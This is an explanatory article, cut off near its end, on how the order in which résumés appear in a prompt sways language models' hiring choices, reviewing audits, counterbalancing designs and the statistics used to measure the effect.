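# Order effects when language models compare job applicants

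## How a language model is asked to choose between applicants

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a job description and several résumés and name the applicant who fits best. The model reads all of this as a single text, so one résumé has to come before another. The order can change the model's choice, even though it has no bearing on who would do the job well. In the best-known measurement, reported in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), 22 models chose the applicant listed first 63.5% of the time.

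An order effect occurs when the order in which applicants are listed changes which one the model chooses. Many papers call this "position bias", though that term can also mean a model's uneven use of different parts of its input. An order effect is called primacy when it favours the first-listed applicant and recency when it favours the last-listed. The simplest measure is the first-listed share, p, which is the share of choices that go to the applicant listed first. A share of 50% means no net order effect.

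### The prompt and the four questions

A screening prompt usually contains a job description, the application material and an instruction. In a typical prompt for two applicants, *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a 2026 audit of hiring by language models, gives the model the role of an expert hiring manager, tells it to decide which candidate is the stronger match, and then supplies the job description and the text of "Resume A" and "Resume B". The model must answer A, B or Tie. In a second version, it must first write two or three sentences explaining its choice. Here, "written reason" means any such explanation, whether the model gives it before or after the verdict.

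Prompts for a single applicant can include more material. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They gave the model the job requirements, one résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. They asked it for a prose summary, ratings from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism and fit, and an overall recommendation from "definitely do not hire" to "definitely hire".

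Employers and auditors commonly ask a model to score one applicant, accept or reject one, choose between two, or rank several. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, distinguish six "decision interfaces". Four of these use one résumé at a time: a decision to shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, and a checklist on which the model marks the evidence for each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The other two are a choice between two résumés, with ties allowed, and a ranking of four.

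An order effect between applicants can arise only when they share a prompt, as they do when a model chooses between them or ranks them. An auditor can avoid this by having the model score each résumé in its own prompt and then comparing the scores. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), which tests whether rewording a résumé changes the model's decision, uses this method and counts the applicant with the higher score as the winner of each pair. The order could still affect the scores if the auditor put five résumés in one prompt and requested a score for each.

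A language model can assess applicants for the same work separately or together. The main analysis in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) has a model evaluate freelancers' profiles one by one for projects on the platform Malt. A follow-up gives Gemini Flash 2.0 three profiles at once and asks it to rank them by probability of hiring, on the grounds that many real recruitment decisions are relative.

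*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) describes a growing body of work that favours comparing applicants over scoring them individually, because relative judgements seem more consistent and closer to human practice. Choices between two applicants can also be used to rank a large pool. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can serve as the comparison step in an ordinary sorting algorithm, or supply the match results for a tournament or for Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. These methods work only if the choices are consistent with one another. An order effect can lead a model to pick Ahmed over Beth, Beth over Carl and Carl over Ahmed, which leaves no top candidate.

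In a forced choice, the model must name one applicant and cannot declare a tie. The temperature setting controls how random the model's output is. At 0 the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, while at 1 the same prompt can produce different choices on different runs.

### The correspondence audit

Most of the evidence on order effects in hiring comes from experiments designed to measure discrimination. These experiments use correspondence audits, in which the auditor prepares applications that match in everything relevant to the job but differ in a cue to the applicant's group. The cue is most often a first name or surname that signals gender, race or caste. If the decisions differ, the cue is the reason.

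The method was first used to study human decision makers. Gaebler and colleagues write that social scientists and government agencies have used it for at least fifty years to study decisions about jobs, housing and criminal charges. Audits of language models often cite a 2004 field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who asked in their title whether Emily and Greg are more employable than Lakisha and Jamal. Researchers have since used the method to find discrimination in private-sector hiring in India.

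The same design works for a language model with few changes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) follows a 2022 correspondence study by Kline, Rose and Walters as closely as possible. It uses 6,007 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States, sampled to match the Fortune 500 firms in the earlier study, and four pairs of fictitious applicants for each posting. Gaebler and colleagues started from 801 real application files and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. To check that the names signalled race and gender, they also asked the models to report both for these applicants. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

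An auditor can measure the order effect in a language model by giving it the same two résumés repeatedly and reversing their order. Each comparison has to start from an empty context, as Rozado's did, so that the model has no memory of the earlier ones. An auditor who sends two résumés to a company cannot control which one the recruiter opens first, or ask for the same decision again with the order reversed.

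### Separating place, label, name and résumé

Suppose a prompt lists "Candidate A: Anna" and then "Candidate B: Mark", each with a résumé, and the model picks Anna. It may have picked her because she was listed first, because of the letter A or her name, or because her résumé was better. It is impossible to tell which from one answer, or even from a thousand answers to prompts built the same way.

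The label that stands for an applicant in the prompt is the easiest of the four to overlook. In one of Rozado's experiments, "Candidate A" replaced every male name and "Candidate B" every female name. The prompt no longer showed anyone's gender, but the models chose Candidate A in 52.3% of cases, which could be mistaken for a small preference for men. When Rozado alternated which gender got which letter, the gap between men and women closed in all the models.

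A model's preference for a label can also be mistaken for a preference for a position. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports on L3TR, a system that picks out the matching résumé from a list. L3TR did especially well when that résumé came first, which looks like primacy. Tests that moved the labels independently of the positions showed that most of the advantage came from the letter "A".

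A language model can favor one name over another even when the names don't signal different groups. Yin and colleagues gave all their fictitious applicants names common among white Americans, to keep race out of the comparison. Claude 3 Haiku still chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 direct comparisons.

The auditor controls for the effects of order, name or label by counterbalancing, which means repeating the comparison with these swapped so that each applicant gets each condition equally often. For two résumés and two names, a full set has four presentations.

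| Presentation | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Résumé 1, as Anna | Résumé 2, as Mark |
| 2 | Résumé 2, as Mark | Résumé 1, as Anna |
| 3 | Résumé 1, as Mark | Résumé 2, as Anna |
| 4 | Résumé 2, as Anna | Résumé 1, as Mark |

Presentations 1 and 2 contain the same two applicants in opposite orders, as do 3 and 4. Presentation 3 keeps the résumés in the same order as presentation 1 but swaps the names. Each résumé and each name therefore comes first in exactly two of the four presentations. If the prompt also labels the applicants A and B, each presentation has to appear twice, once with the first applicant labeled A and once with the first applicant labeled B, which makes eight presentations.

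Yin and colleagues used the four-way design with four professions, four levels of résumé quality, two genders and six pairs of names within each gender, for a total of 768 comparisons per model at each temperature. Longer lists require far more comparisons, since two applicants can be listed in 2 orders, three in 6 and four in 24. Roy and colleagues tested all 24. Ten applicants can be listed in more than 3.6 million orders, so an auditor can only test a sample of them.

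Many audits limit how many times they show each pair of applicants. Rozado showed each pair of CVs twice, swapping the names in between. If the CVs stay in the same order, a win for the first CV both times could reflect primacy or a better CV, and only an average over many pairs can separate the two. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), which tests whether models favour résumé text they wrote themselves, shows each pair once, in random order. Over many comparisons, this keeps an order effect from systematically helping one side, but it doesn't show which individual decisions would have changed if the order had been reversed.

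### The net order share

When a model sees each pair of applicants in both orders and must choose one each time, it can choose the first-listed applicant both times, the second-listed applicant both times, or the same person both times. F, S and C denote the shares of pairs with these three results, so F + S + C = 1.

The first-listed share follows from a count of wins. A pair in F gives the first place two wins out of two, and a pair in S gives it none. A pair in C gives it exactly one, because the winning applicant stood first in one presentation and second in the other. Therefore

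p = F + C/2.

Doubling this and subtracting 1, in the form F + S + C, leaves

2p − 1 = F − S.

This quantity is the net order share. It is positive under primacy and negative under recency.

Take 100 invented pairs, shown in both orders, for 200 choices. In 40 pairs the first place wins twice, in 10 the second place wins twice, and in 50 the same applicant wins twice. The first place collects 80 + 0 + 50 = 130 wins, so p is 65%. The net order share is 30%, which is also 40 minus 10. Quite different models would produce the same figure:

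| First place wins both | Second place wins both | Same applicant wins both | First-listed share | Net order share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 70 | 65% | 30% |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 65% | 30% |
| 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% | 30% |

When the order changes, the winner changes in 30 of 100 pairs in the top row and in every pair in the bottom row. The net order share is therefore the minimum share of pairs that switched. The actual share may be much higher, because primacy in some pairs cancels recency in others, so a model can choose the first-listed applicant 50% of the time even if every choice depends on the order.

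The alternative measure F + S, the share of pairs that switched at all, includes switches that happen by chance. A model that picked by coin toss would put 25% of pairs in F, 25% in S and 50% in C, so half its pairs would switch although order had no influence. These chance switches cancel to zero on average in the net order share. F + S is informative near temperature 0, where little randomness remains, or when the auditor repeats each presentation many times.

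A switch also doesn't show whether the model has no preference between the two applicants or a fragile preference, which is a real preference that the order of listing can overturn. The identity holds only for forced choices, because the three groups don't cover every case when ties are allowed.

### Cohen's h, and two ways of using it

Papers often add a standardised effect size, Cohen's h, which measures the distance between two proportions:

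h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂).

The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a difference of a few points matters more than near the middle. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 on the stretched scale is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Studies of order effects use two different values for p₂. Yin and colleagues compare one share with the 50% expected by chance. Christopher Taylor was chosen 82 times out of 128, or 64%, which gives h = 0.29. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, compares the two shares with each other. In that report, 20 models chose between people for promotions, university places, loans and other benefits, and picked the first-listed person 57.2% of the time and the second 42.8%. This also gives h = 0.29, although the first-listed person's share is only about 7 points above an even split, while Taylor's is 14 points above.

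One use measures the distance from p to 50%, which is arcsin(2p − 1), the arcsine of the net order share. The other measures the distance from p to 1 − p, which is exactly twice as large.

| First-listed share | Net order share | h against 50% | h between the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 65% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.41 | 0.82 |
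| 80% | 60% | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.93 | 1.85 |

Choosing the first-listed applicant 70% of the time can therefore count as a small-to-medium effect in one paper and a large one in another. Comparing the percentages directly avoids this problem.

### How hiring products present applicants

Whether order effects reach real applicants depends on how employers' software builds its prompts. Vendors mostly describe assessing applicants against the employer's criteria. Greenhouse's recruiting software uses AI to compare a candidate's résumé with requirements that the hiring team has set and weighted, then places the candidate in a category such as Strong, Good, Partial or Limited. Recruiters make the decisions. Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review* returns one of three results for each criterion: the candidate meets it, the candidate does not meet it, or the AI could not determine which.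 ADP's *Profile Relevance FAQ’s* (2026) describe comparing the applicant's experience and skills with the job description.

A recruiter can see a ranked list even if the model did not rank the applicants. Hireology's *AI Match*, a feature still in beta, checks each candidate for a set of attributes and moves those with the most matches to the top, which only requires counting. Indeed's screening tool starts on an application as soon as the candidate applies, which also suggests that it assesses applicants one at a time.

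That is suggestive but not proof, because software could send twenty résumés to a model in one request and still get back a separate verdict on each. Greenhouse does not state how many résumés share a prompt, and the number does not appear to be public for the other products either.

Less is known about how models are used outside these products. Castleman and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters use general-purpose models on their own, sometimes without their employer's approval. They also suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies screen applicants with models that nobody has adapted to the task. If a recruiter pastes three résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best one, the order of the résumés can affect the answer. There are no reliable statistics on how often this happens, which Castleman and colleagues attribute to business secrecy.

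## Forced choices between closely matched applicants

An order effect is easiest to see when two applicants are about equally qualified and the model has to choose one. The 63.5% figure comes from a test of this kind by Rozado, released as a preprint in May 2025 and published in PeerJ Computer Science in 2026. The audit was mainly about gender. Rozado measured the order effect afterwards by counting how often the first-listed applicant had won in his first experiment.

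### How the audit worked

Rozado asked ChatGPT for 100 popular professions and cut the list to 70 by removing redundant entries. Thirteen language models then wrote all the CVs and job descriptions, ten of each per profession, for a total of 700 CVs and 700 job descriptions. Each CV had to be 300 to 800 words long and include realistic employers, cities and achievements, without a personal name or any hint of gender. To vary the documents, he used seven versions of the CV prompt and five of the job prompt, and set the temperature at random between 0 and 1.

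For each job description, he drew two CVs from the same profession. He put a male first name at the top of one and a female first name at the top of the other, with random surnames. The first names came from two lists of 110, and nearly all of them are clearly male or female (Jordan and Cameron are among the exceptions).

Each of the 22 models read the job description and both CVs and had to select the more suitable candidate. Rozado then cleared the context, swapped the two names and asked again at the same temperature. With 22 models, 700 job descriptions and two presentations, this came to 30,800 requests.

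The models answered at length, so Rozado had GPT-4o-mini read each answer and extract the name of the winner. He did not analyse the reasons the models gave. He discarded about 0.4% of the answers, such as those where the model refused to choose or the extracted name matched neither applicant. This left 30,690 valid choices.

Using GPT-4o-mini to extract the chosen names could in principle create an order effect of its own, if it returned the first-listed name whenever an answer was unclear. But to turn an even split into 63.5% for the first-listed applicant, it would have had to misread 27% of the answers that favoured the second. Rozado checked a subset by hand and was confident that the vast majority of the extracted names were right.

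### The order result

The models chose the first-listed applicant 63.5% of the time, which is odds of 1.74 to 1. After correction for multiple tests, 21 of the 22 models favoured the first-listed applicant by a statistically significant margin.

The exception was gemini-2.0-flash-thinking, a Google model that reasons at length before it answers, which favoured the applicant listed second. Reasoning alone does not explain the reversal, because o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also reason before answering and favoured the applicant listed first. Rozado looked for a link between a model's size or reasoning and its gender preference and found none, but he did not report the same analysis for order.

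The net order share is 27%, so if a model compares each pair in both orders, the winner changes in at least 27 of every 100 pairs. It is not clear whether Rozado's models compared each pair in both orders.

Rozado describes the first experiment as swapping the names between the CVs. He writes that a later experiment, which used the labels "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", swapped the candidates' positions "as in Experiment 1". The two descriptions agree if "candidate" means the name at the top of the page, because swapping the names moves Anna from first to second and Mark from second to first while both CVs stay in place. Rozado's next study used the same design, and he says explicitly there that the first document stays first and only the gender of its author changes. The CVs in the hiring audit probably stayed in place too.

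In that case, nobody can tell from Rozado's data how many pairs would have switched. The average is still informative because he drew the CVs at random, so the better one should have come first about half the time. The 27% therefore estimates what a test in both orders would have shown.

The remaining worry is that better CVs happened to be listed first more than half the time. This would matter most if all 22 models saw the same 700 pairs and always chose the better CV, whatever its place. The share of choices going to the first-listed CV would then depend only on the random order of the CVs, and would average 50% with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. Rozado found a share 13.5 points above 50%, or about seven standard deviations, which is too large a difference for chance in the ordering to explain.

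### Gender, labels and pronouns

Rozado presented each pair twice, swapping the names so that a woman was listed first once and a man first once. A preference for the first-listed applicant therefore could not produce a gap between men and women, and Rozado could measure both effects from the same choices. The models chose women 56.9% of the time, 6.9 points above an even split. The preference for the first-listed applicant was about twice as large, at 13.5 points.

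All 22 models showed a statistically significant preference for women. The preference appeared in all 70 professions, though it was not significant for carpenters, and it was stronger in professions where more of the workers are women (a correlation of 0.48 with the female share of US employment). Yin and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini chose women 54.8% of the time at temperature 0, with similar trends in Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B.

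When Rozado added a line to each CV giving the applicant's gender, the women's share rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. When he replaced the names with letters, Candidate A won 52.3% of the time, with twelve models significantly preferring A and two preferring B. He suggests that the letters may imply an order and that future audits could try labels with no natural sequence.

In another experiment, one applicant in each pair had pronouns after the name, "he/him" for men and "she/her" for women, and the other had none. Rozado showed each pair twice and moved the pronouns to the other applicant the second time. The models chose the applicant with pronouns 53.0% of the time, and 17 of them showed a significant preference. The advantage held for both men and women.

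The gender gap nearly vanished when the models rated CVs one at a time. On a scale from 1 to 10, CVs with a female name averaged 8.65 and CVs with a male name averaged 8.61. The difference was statistically significant in the pooled ratings but not in any single model. The gap was 9% of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.09), which Rozado calls negligible.

In his later study, Rozado cites this result as a sign that models are fairer when they assess people individually. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments differ in the task as well as in the number of applicants. In the paired test the models had a job description, while the rating prompt contained only the CV and asked about "overall suitability for a professional role".

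The two effects may also be closer in size than they look. In a forced choice, even a slight preference decides the winner, but it changes an average score by only a few hundredths of a point. If the score gaps between the female-named and male-named versions of a CV followed a bell curve, a d of 0.09 would put the female-named version ahead about 54% of the time, which is not very far from the 56.9% in the forced choices. This conversion is rough, since models tend to give round scores and many of the gaps were probably zero.

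### What the statistics support

Rozado reports a Cohen's h of 0.55 for the order effect, which compares the two shares with each other. Comparing one share with 50% instead gives an h of 0.27, closer to a small effect than a medium one.

His significance tests have a related problem. They produce a z value, which measures how many standard errors separate a result from what chance would give. For N choices and a first-listed share of p, the appropriate test compares p with 50%:

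z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/N) = (2p − 1)√N.

Rozado used a two-proportion test, which is meant for two separate groups, such as patients who took a drug and patients who took a placebo. It treats 63.5% and 36.5% as results from two independent samples of 30,690 choices each:

z = (2p − 1) / √(0.5/N) = (2p − 1)√(2N).

The choices form a single sample, because every win for the applicant in first position is a loss for the one in second. Treating them as two samples inflates z by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 41%. The same correction applies to all of his paired experiments.

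| Who won | Share | Reported h | h against 50% | Reported z | Corrected z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-listed applicant | 63.5% | 0.55 | 0.27 | 67.0 | 47.4 |
| Woman, gender shown by name | 56.9% | 0.28 | 0.14 | 34.0 | 24.0 |
| Woman, gender also stated | 58.9% | 0.36 | 0.18 | 44.0 | 31.1 |
| Candidate A | 52.3% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Applicant with pronouns | 53.0% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 14.8 | 10.4 |

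The overall verdicts do not change, because a z of about 2 is enough for significance at the usual 5% level. Rozado's confidence interval for the odds, 1.70 to 1.78, does not have this problem and matches a calculation from a single sample.

The error could matter more for his counts of individual models. Each model made about 1,400 choices. With the two-proportion test, a share counts as significant from about 51.9%, but the correct threshold is about 52.6%. A model with no preference would be wrongly counted as having one about 17% of the time instead of 5%, before any correction for multiple tests. This hardly affects the order result, where the average share is far above both thresholds. The averages for the letter A and for pronouns, 52.3% and 53.0%, are close to the thresholds, so the counts of 12 and 17 models are less secure.

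Both versions of the test also assume that every choice is independent, although each pair of CVs appears twice. This repetition makes the gender estimate vary less than the formula assumes. If one CV is clearly better and wins both times, it wins once as a woman's and once as a man's, so its quality favours neither gender. This could offset some or all of the inflation in the gender figures, and the same applies to the figures for labels and pronouns.

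Repetition has the opposite effect on the order result, assuming the CVs stayed in place. When one CV is clearly better, its position wins both times, so the second presentation adds less new information. Even if the second choice always repeated the first, leaving the audit with only half as many independent choices, z would fall to 33.5, still far beyond what chance could produce.

### Promotions, loans and layoffs

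In January 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a think tank in New York, published a follow-up in which Rozado extended the design beyond hiring. He set up 24 kinds of decision about two people. In 12 of them the chosen person would get something good, such as a promotion, a mortgage, a university place or an organ transplant. In the other 12 the chosen person would be laid off, evicted, arrested, deported or otherwise harmed.

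For each kind of decision, ten models wrote 50 documents, such as managers' evaluations or letters of application. Each of 20 models then chose one person from each of 50 pairs per decision, and did so again with the gender labels swapped. The models ran at their default temperatures. The 12 favourable decisions produced 23,983 valid choices in the gender experiment.

The first-listed person won 57.2% of the favourable choices, for a net order share of 14.4%. Many of the models, but not all, favoured the first-listed person. Similar effects appeared when the two people differed in ethnicity instead of gender.

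The 57.2% is an average that includes decisions about op-eds, asylum claims and custody disputes, so it is not a hiring figure. Only the promotion and the board nomination come close to choosing a job applicant. The models, documents and temperatures also differed from those in the hiring audit, so the drop from 63.5% does not show that order effects were weakening.

The evidence for this order effect is good, but weaker than the evidence for the one in hiring. Rozado again describes the test as a two-proportion test, but its z value of 22.7 is close to what a one-sample test gives, so the comparable figure from the hiring audit is 47, not 67. Chance differences in how often the better document is listed first also matter more here. If every model saw the same 600 pairs and always preferred the better document, the first-listed share would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points,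 and 57.2% would be 3.5 standard deviations above an even split.

In the unfavourable decisions, order effects were "much less apparent or absent". Rozado gives no percentage for these effects, so it is hard to judge how much smaller they were. An average near 50% could also result from some models favouring the first place and others favouring the second.

If the models simply tended to name whoever came first, they should have laid off and evicted the first-listed person more often too. If they tended to think better of whoever came first, they should have laid off the second-listed person more often. A mixture of the two would fit the results, because the tendencies would add up when being chosen is good and cancel out when it is bad. Alternatively, the documents for the unfavourable decisions may have been less evenly matched, leaving less room for order to matter. The study was not designed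 to tell these explanations apart.

Gender followed a similar pattern. The models chose women in 56.4% of the favourable decisions, and in 54.1% when only names signalled gender. This preference was significant in all but two of the favourable decisions, both medical. In the unfavourable decisions the models chose men 51.3% of the time, a difference that Rozado considers mostly inconsequential. The only unfavourable decision with a significant gap was a relationship dispute, in which the models were more likely to blame the man.

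For ethnicity, Rozado used names common among Black, white, Hispanic and Asian Americans and stated the person's ethnicity in the document. Most models showed no significant differences. Across all favourable choices, white candidates won slightly less often than the others, but the association was tiny (a Cramér's V of 0.035, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). When Rozado removed the stated ethnicity and left only the names, the four groups won about equally often. He found no significant differences in the unfavourable decisions.

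The Manhattan Institute called the effects "measurable, albeit modest" in its press release, *New Report* (2026). That is fair for gender and ethnicity, but whether the order effect is modest depends on the decision. A net order share of 14.4% means that reversing the list would change the outcome for at least one pair in seven.

### Synthetic CVs and close matches

Rozado concedes that the documents in both studies were synthetic. Real CVs vary more in format and contain informal cues that a model might read differently, and men and women may describe the same work in different ways. He expects the synthetic CVs to resemble real ones reasonably well because the models that wrote them had learned from large amounts of internet text.

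The models that wrote the CVs were also among the 22 that judged them, so a model might favour CVs in its own style, a kind of preference that *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* investigates. This should not have affected the order result, because a model's own CVs were as likely to come second as first.

The close matching matters more than the forced choice. Similar prompts produced all of the CVs, so the applicants for each job were about equally strong. The models also rated them highly, with an average above 8.6 on a scale where 8 means "very good" and 9 means "excellent". Rozado acknowledges that the audit cannot show what happens when one applicant is clearly better, but he argues that it resembles the last stage of real hiring, when an employer chooses among a few finalists with similar qualifications.

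That argument is reasonable for finalists, but many employers would use a language model at the start of hiring, when they receive hundreds of applications of very uneven quality. Applying the 63.5% figure to that stage would require further evidence.

Rozado also notes that most of the effects he measured were very small to moderate and would probably have limited impact on any single case. This is least true of the order effect, which was the largest. If changing the order would change at least 27 of every 100 close decisions, then order decides the outcome for the applicants in those cases.

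In a newsletter summary, *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) also drew a broader conclusion, that the models' answers may seem logically sound but lack "grounding in principled reasoning". The order result partly supports this. In at least some cases, a model that picks the first-listed applicant and cites her qualifications has left out the influence of order. But when two applicants are equally good, any choice between them has to rest on something other than merit. A coin toss would be no more principled, although it would not consistently favour the same position.

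### Newer models

The hiring audit tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, and much smaller ones such as Mistral 7B. The follow-up added models from spring 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models have since been superseded, and nobody appears to have rerun either study on models from 2026.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun. It tested nine fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 8 to 36 billion parameters. Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and many versions of an "Additional Information" section about activities and interests. Each comparison paired a résumé that included this section with the same résumé without it, in both orders and at temperature 0.

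When the prompt ruled out a tie, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. Content still had some influence, since résumés with the extra section won about 59% to 65% of the time, depending on what the section contained. Each pair was shown in both orders, which avoids the ambiguity in Rozado's design. However, the two résumés in each pair were almost identical, so they were even more closely matched than his. The result shows that strong primacy in forced choices persisted in models newer than those of early 2025, at least among small open-weight models.

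*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested larger models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two large open-weight models. The models ranked four candidates at a time, with ties allowed. Being listed first raised a candidate by an average of 0.11 places (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18), which is a weak primacy effect. This result can't be converted into a first-listed share, because the models ranked four people and did not have to separate them.

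Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately left out forced choices. They argue that a model required to rank one of two identical applications above the other can only answer arbitrarily, and that position will be the only systematic part of its answer. An audit that forced this choice would therefore measure the effect of its own instructions.

The objection applies fully to identical applications but less to Rozado's pairs, which contained two different CVs, so a careful reader could have found a reason to prefer one. An employer with a single vacancy also has to choose one applicant. In late 2026, Roy and colleagues also found that the order of two résumés significantly changed which one a model selected.

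## Whether order breaks ties or overturns real preferences

When reversing the list changes the winner, the order may only have broken a tie, or it may have overturned a real preference. Breaking a tie does the employer little harm, but overturning a preference leaves the employer with the less preferred applicant. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin and colleagues set out to distinguish these cases in GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all small models released in 2024.

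### Résumés and paint colours

GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés for mechanical engineers, registered nurses, journalists and real estate agents. Each set of four began with an outstanding candidate and ended with one who had minimal experience and few or no achievements. Yin and colleagues named the four quality tiers Best, Good, Mediocre and Weak, and compared neighbouring tiers to check that the higher one won more often.

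Within each tier, they then searched for close matches. They kept a set of three résumés only if each one won in at least one of the six possible orders, and from that set they took a pair in which the model did not consistently prefer either résumé. The chosen résumés could differ between models.

Each model made 768 comparisons at each temperature, 192 in each tier, and every comparison was between two men or two women. The prompt listed "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2" and forced a choice by asking for the name of the stronger one, without an explanation.

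In a parallel test, the models chose the better of two colours for a child's room. The colours also came in four tiers, from Ideal (pairs such as Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue) through Fair and Plain to Harsh (pairs such as Onyx and Obsidian). The test ran each order 50 times per model at each temperature.

Colours have no gender or ethnicity to confound the comparison. Their names are also all short, whereas weak résumés are probably shorter than strong ones, so a difference between résumé tiers could come from length. The résumé prompt always put "Candidate 1" first, so an effect of the label could be mistaken for an effect of order. The colour prompt had no labels.

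### Primacy among strong résumés, recency among weak ones

The direction of the order effect depended on quality. These are the first-listed shares at temperature 1:

| Model | Best | Good | Mediocre | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first-listed applicant when both were excellent and the second-listed when both were poor. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku switched between the Best and Good tiers, and Llama 3 8B switched one tier lower. The colours gave a similar picture:

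| Model | Ideal | Fair | Plain | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |

Averaging over the résumé tiers would hide the change in the direction of the order effect. Across all four tiers, the first-listed share was about 32% for GPT-4o-mini, 19% for Claude 3 Haiku and 43% for Llama 3 8B. An auditor who pooled the tiers would therefore report recency in every model, while one who used only excellent résumés would report primacy. Rozado's highly rated CVs were closest to the Best tier, so the primacy he found fits this pattern.

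The sizes of these effects are a poor guide to ordinary applicants, because Yin and colleagues picked pairs in which neither résumé won consistently. At temperature 0, these are nearly the same as pairs in which the order decides the winner. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of how language models judge text, also reports that order effects are strongest when the gap in quality is small. But the selection did not determine whether the first or second résumé would win, so the switch from primacy to recency is a real finding, even though a first-listed share of 100% or 0% is not typical.

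Yin and colleagues repeated the colour test, but not the résumé test, on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. It chose the first-listed colour 91% of the time in the highest tier, and 16%, 4% and 2% of the time in successively lower tiers. The preference for the first-listed résumé among strong ones may not carry over to the models of late 2026, since the four that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second.

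To explain the switch, Yin and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that a model compares each option with an implicit standard learned from its training data. If the model exaggerates how far the first option is from that standard, a good résumé looks even better in first place and a poor one looks even worse.

They also consider the classical explanations of order effects in people, such as limited memory, and conclude that these do not readily explain the switch. In some experiments, though, people showed a similar switch, tending to prefer the first of two attractive options and the second of two unattractive ones. The human evidence is mixed, since Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, found that being first raised people's preference even for a criminal.

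### Three applicants and the middle place

Each model compared every trio in all six orders, making 960 comparisons per temperature. The table gives the share of wins for the first, middle and last positions at temperature 1.

| Model | Best | Good | Mediocre | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90 / 9 / 1 | 8 / 86 / 6 | 2 / 92 / 6 | 3 / 82 / 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52 / 20 / 28 | 29 / 47 / 24 | 6 / 36 / 58 | 2 / 24 / 74 |
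| Llama 3 8B | 61 / 16 / 23 | 48 / 15 / 37 | 9 / 38 / 52 | 3 / 35 / 62 |

Among the strongest résumés, the models again favoured the first position. Among weaker ones, the preferences of Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B shifted towards the last position, while GPT-4o-mini's shifted to the middle and stayed there, which Yin and colleagues call a centrality bias. Claude 3 Haiku showed a milder version of this bias in the Good tier, and Llama 3 8B never favoured the middle.

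GPT-4o-mini may have preferred second place, or the label "Candidate 2", rather than the middle itself. In lists of two, it had chosen the second applicant 77%, 97% and 100% of the time in the same three tiers, so either preference would explain both sets of results. The label cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini also chose the middle of three Plain colours, which had no labels, 83% of the time. Among Harsh colours, however, it preferred the last.

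Psychologists have found that people often favour the middle item in a row, and that people who believe important people sit in the middle are more likely to choose the central candidate for a job from a photograph of five. These findings predate the work of Yin and colleagues, who present the centrality bias as new in people as well as in machines.

Some of the reported significance tests for the trios are hard to interpret. For Claude 3 Haiku's Best tier, the paper reports a chi-square of 19.98 and a p-value of 0.18, but with three places to choose from, that chi-square corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00005. The published figures may be averages over the four professions, in which case several results that look insignificant are probably significant.

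### Robust preference, fragile preference and indifference

Yin and colleagues compare a model's choices at two temperatures to distinguish order breaking ties from order overturning real preferences. They show the model the applicants in both orders equally often and count how often it picks each applicant.

- The model has a robust preference for an applicant if she wins nearly every time at temperature 0, whatever the order.
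- It has a fragile preference if the two applicants split the wins about evenly at temperature 0, because the order decides, but one of them wins more often at temperature 1.
- It is indifferent if they split the wins evenly at both temperatures.

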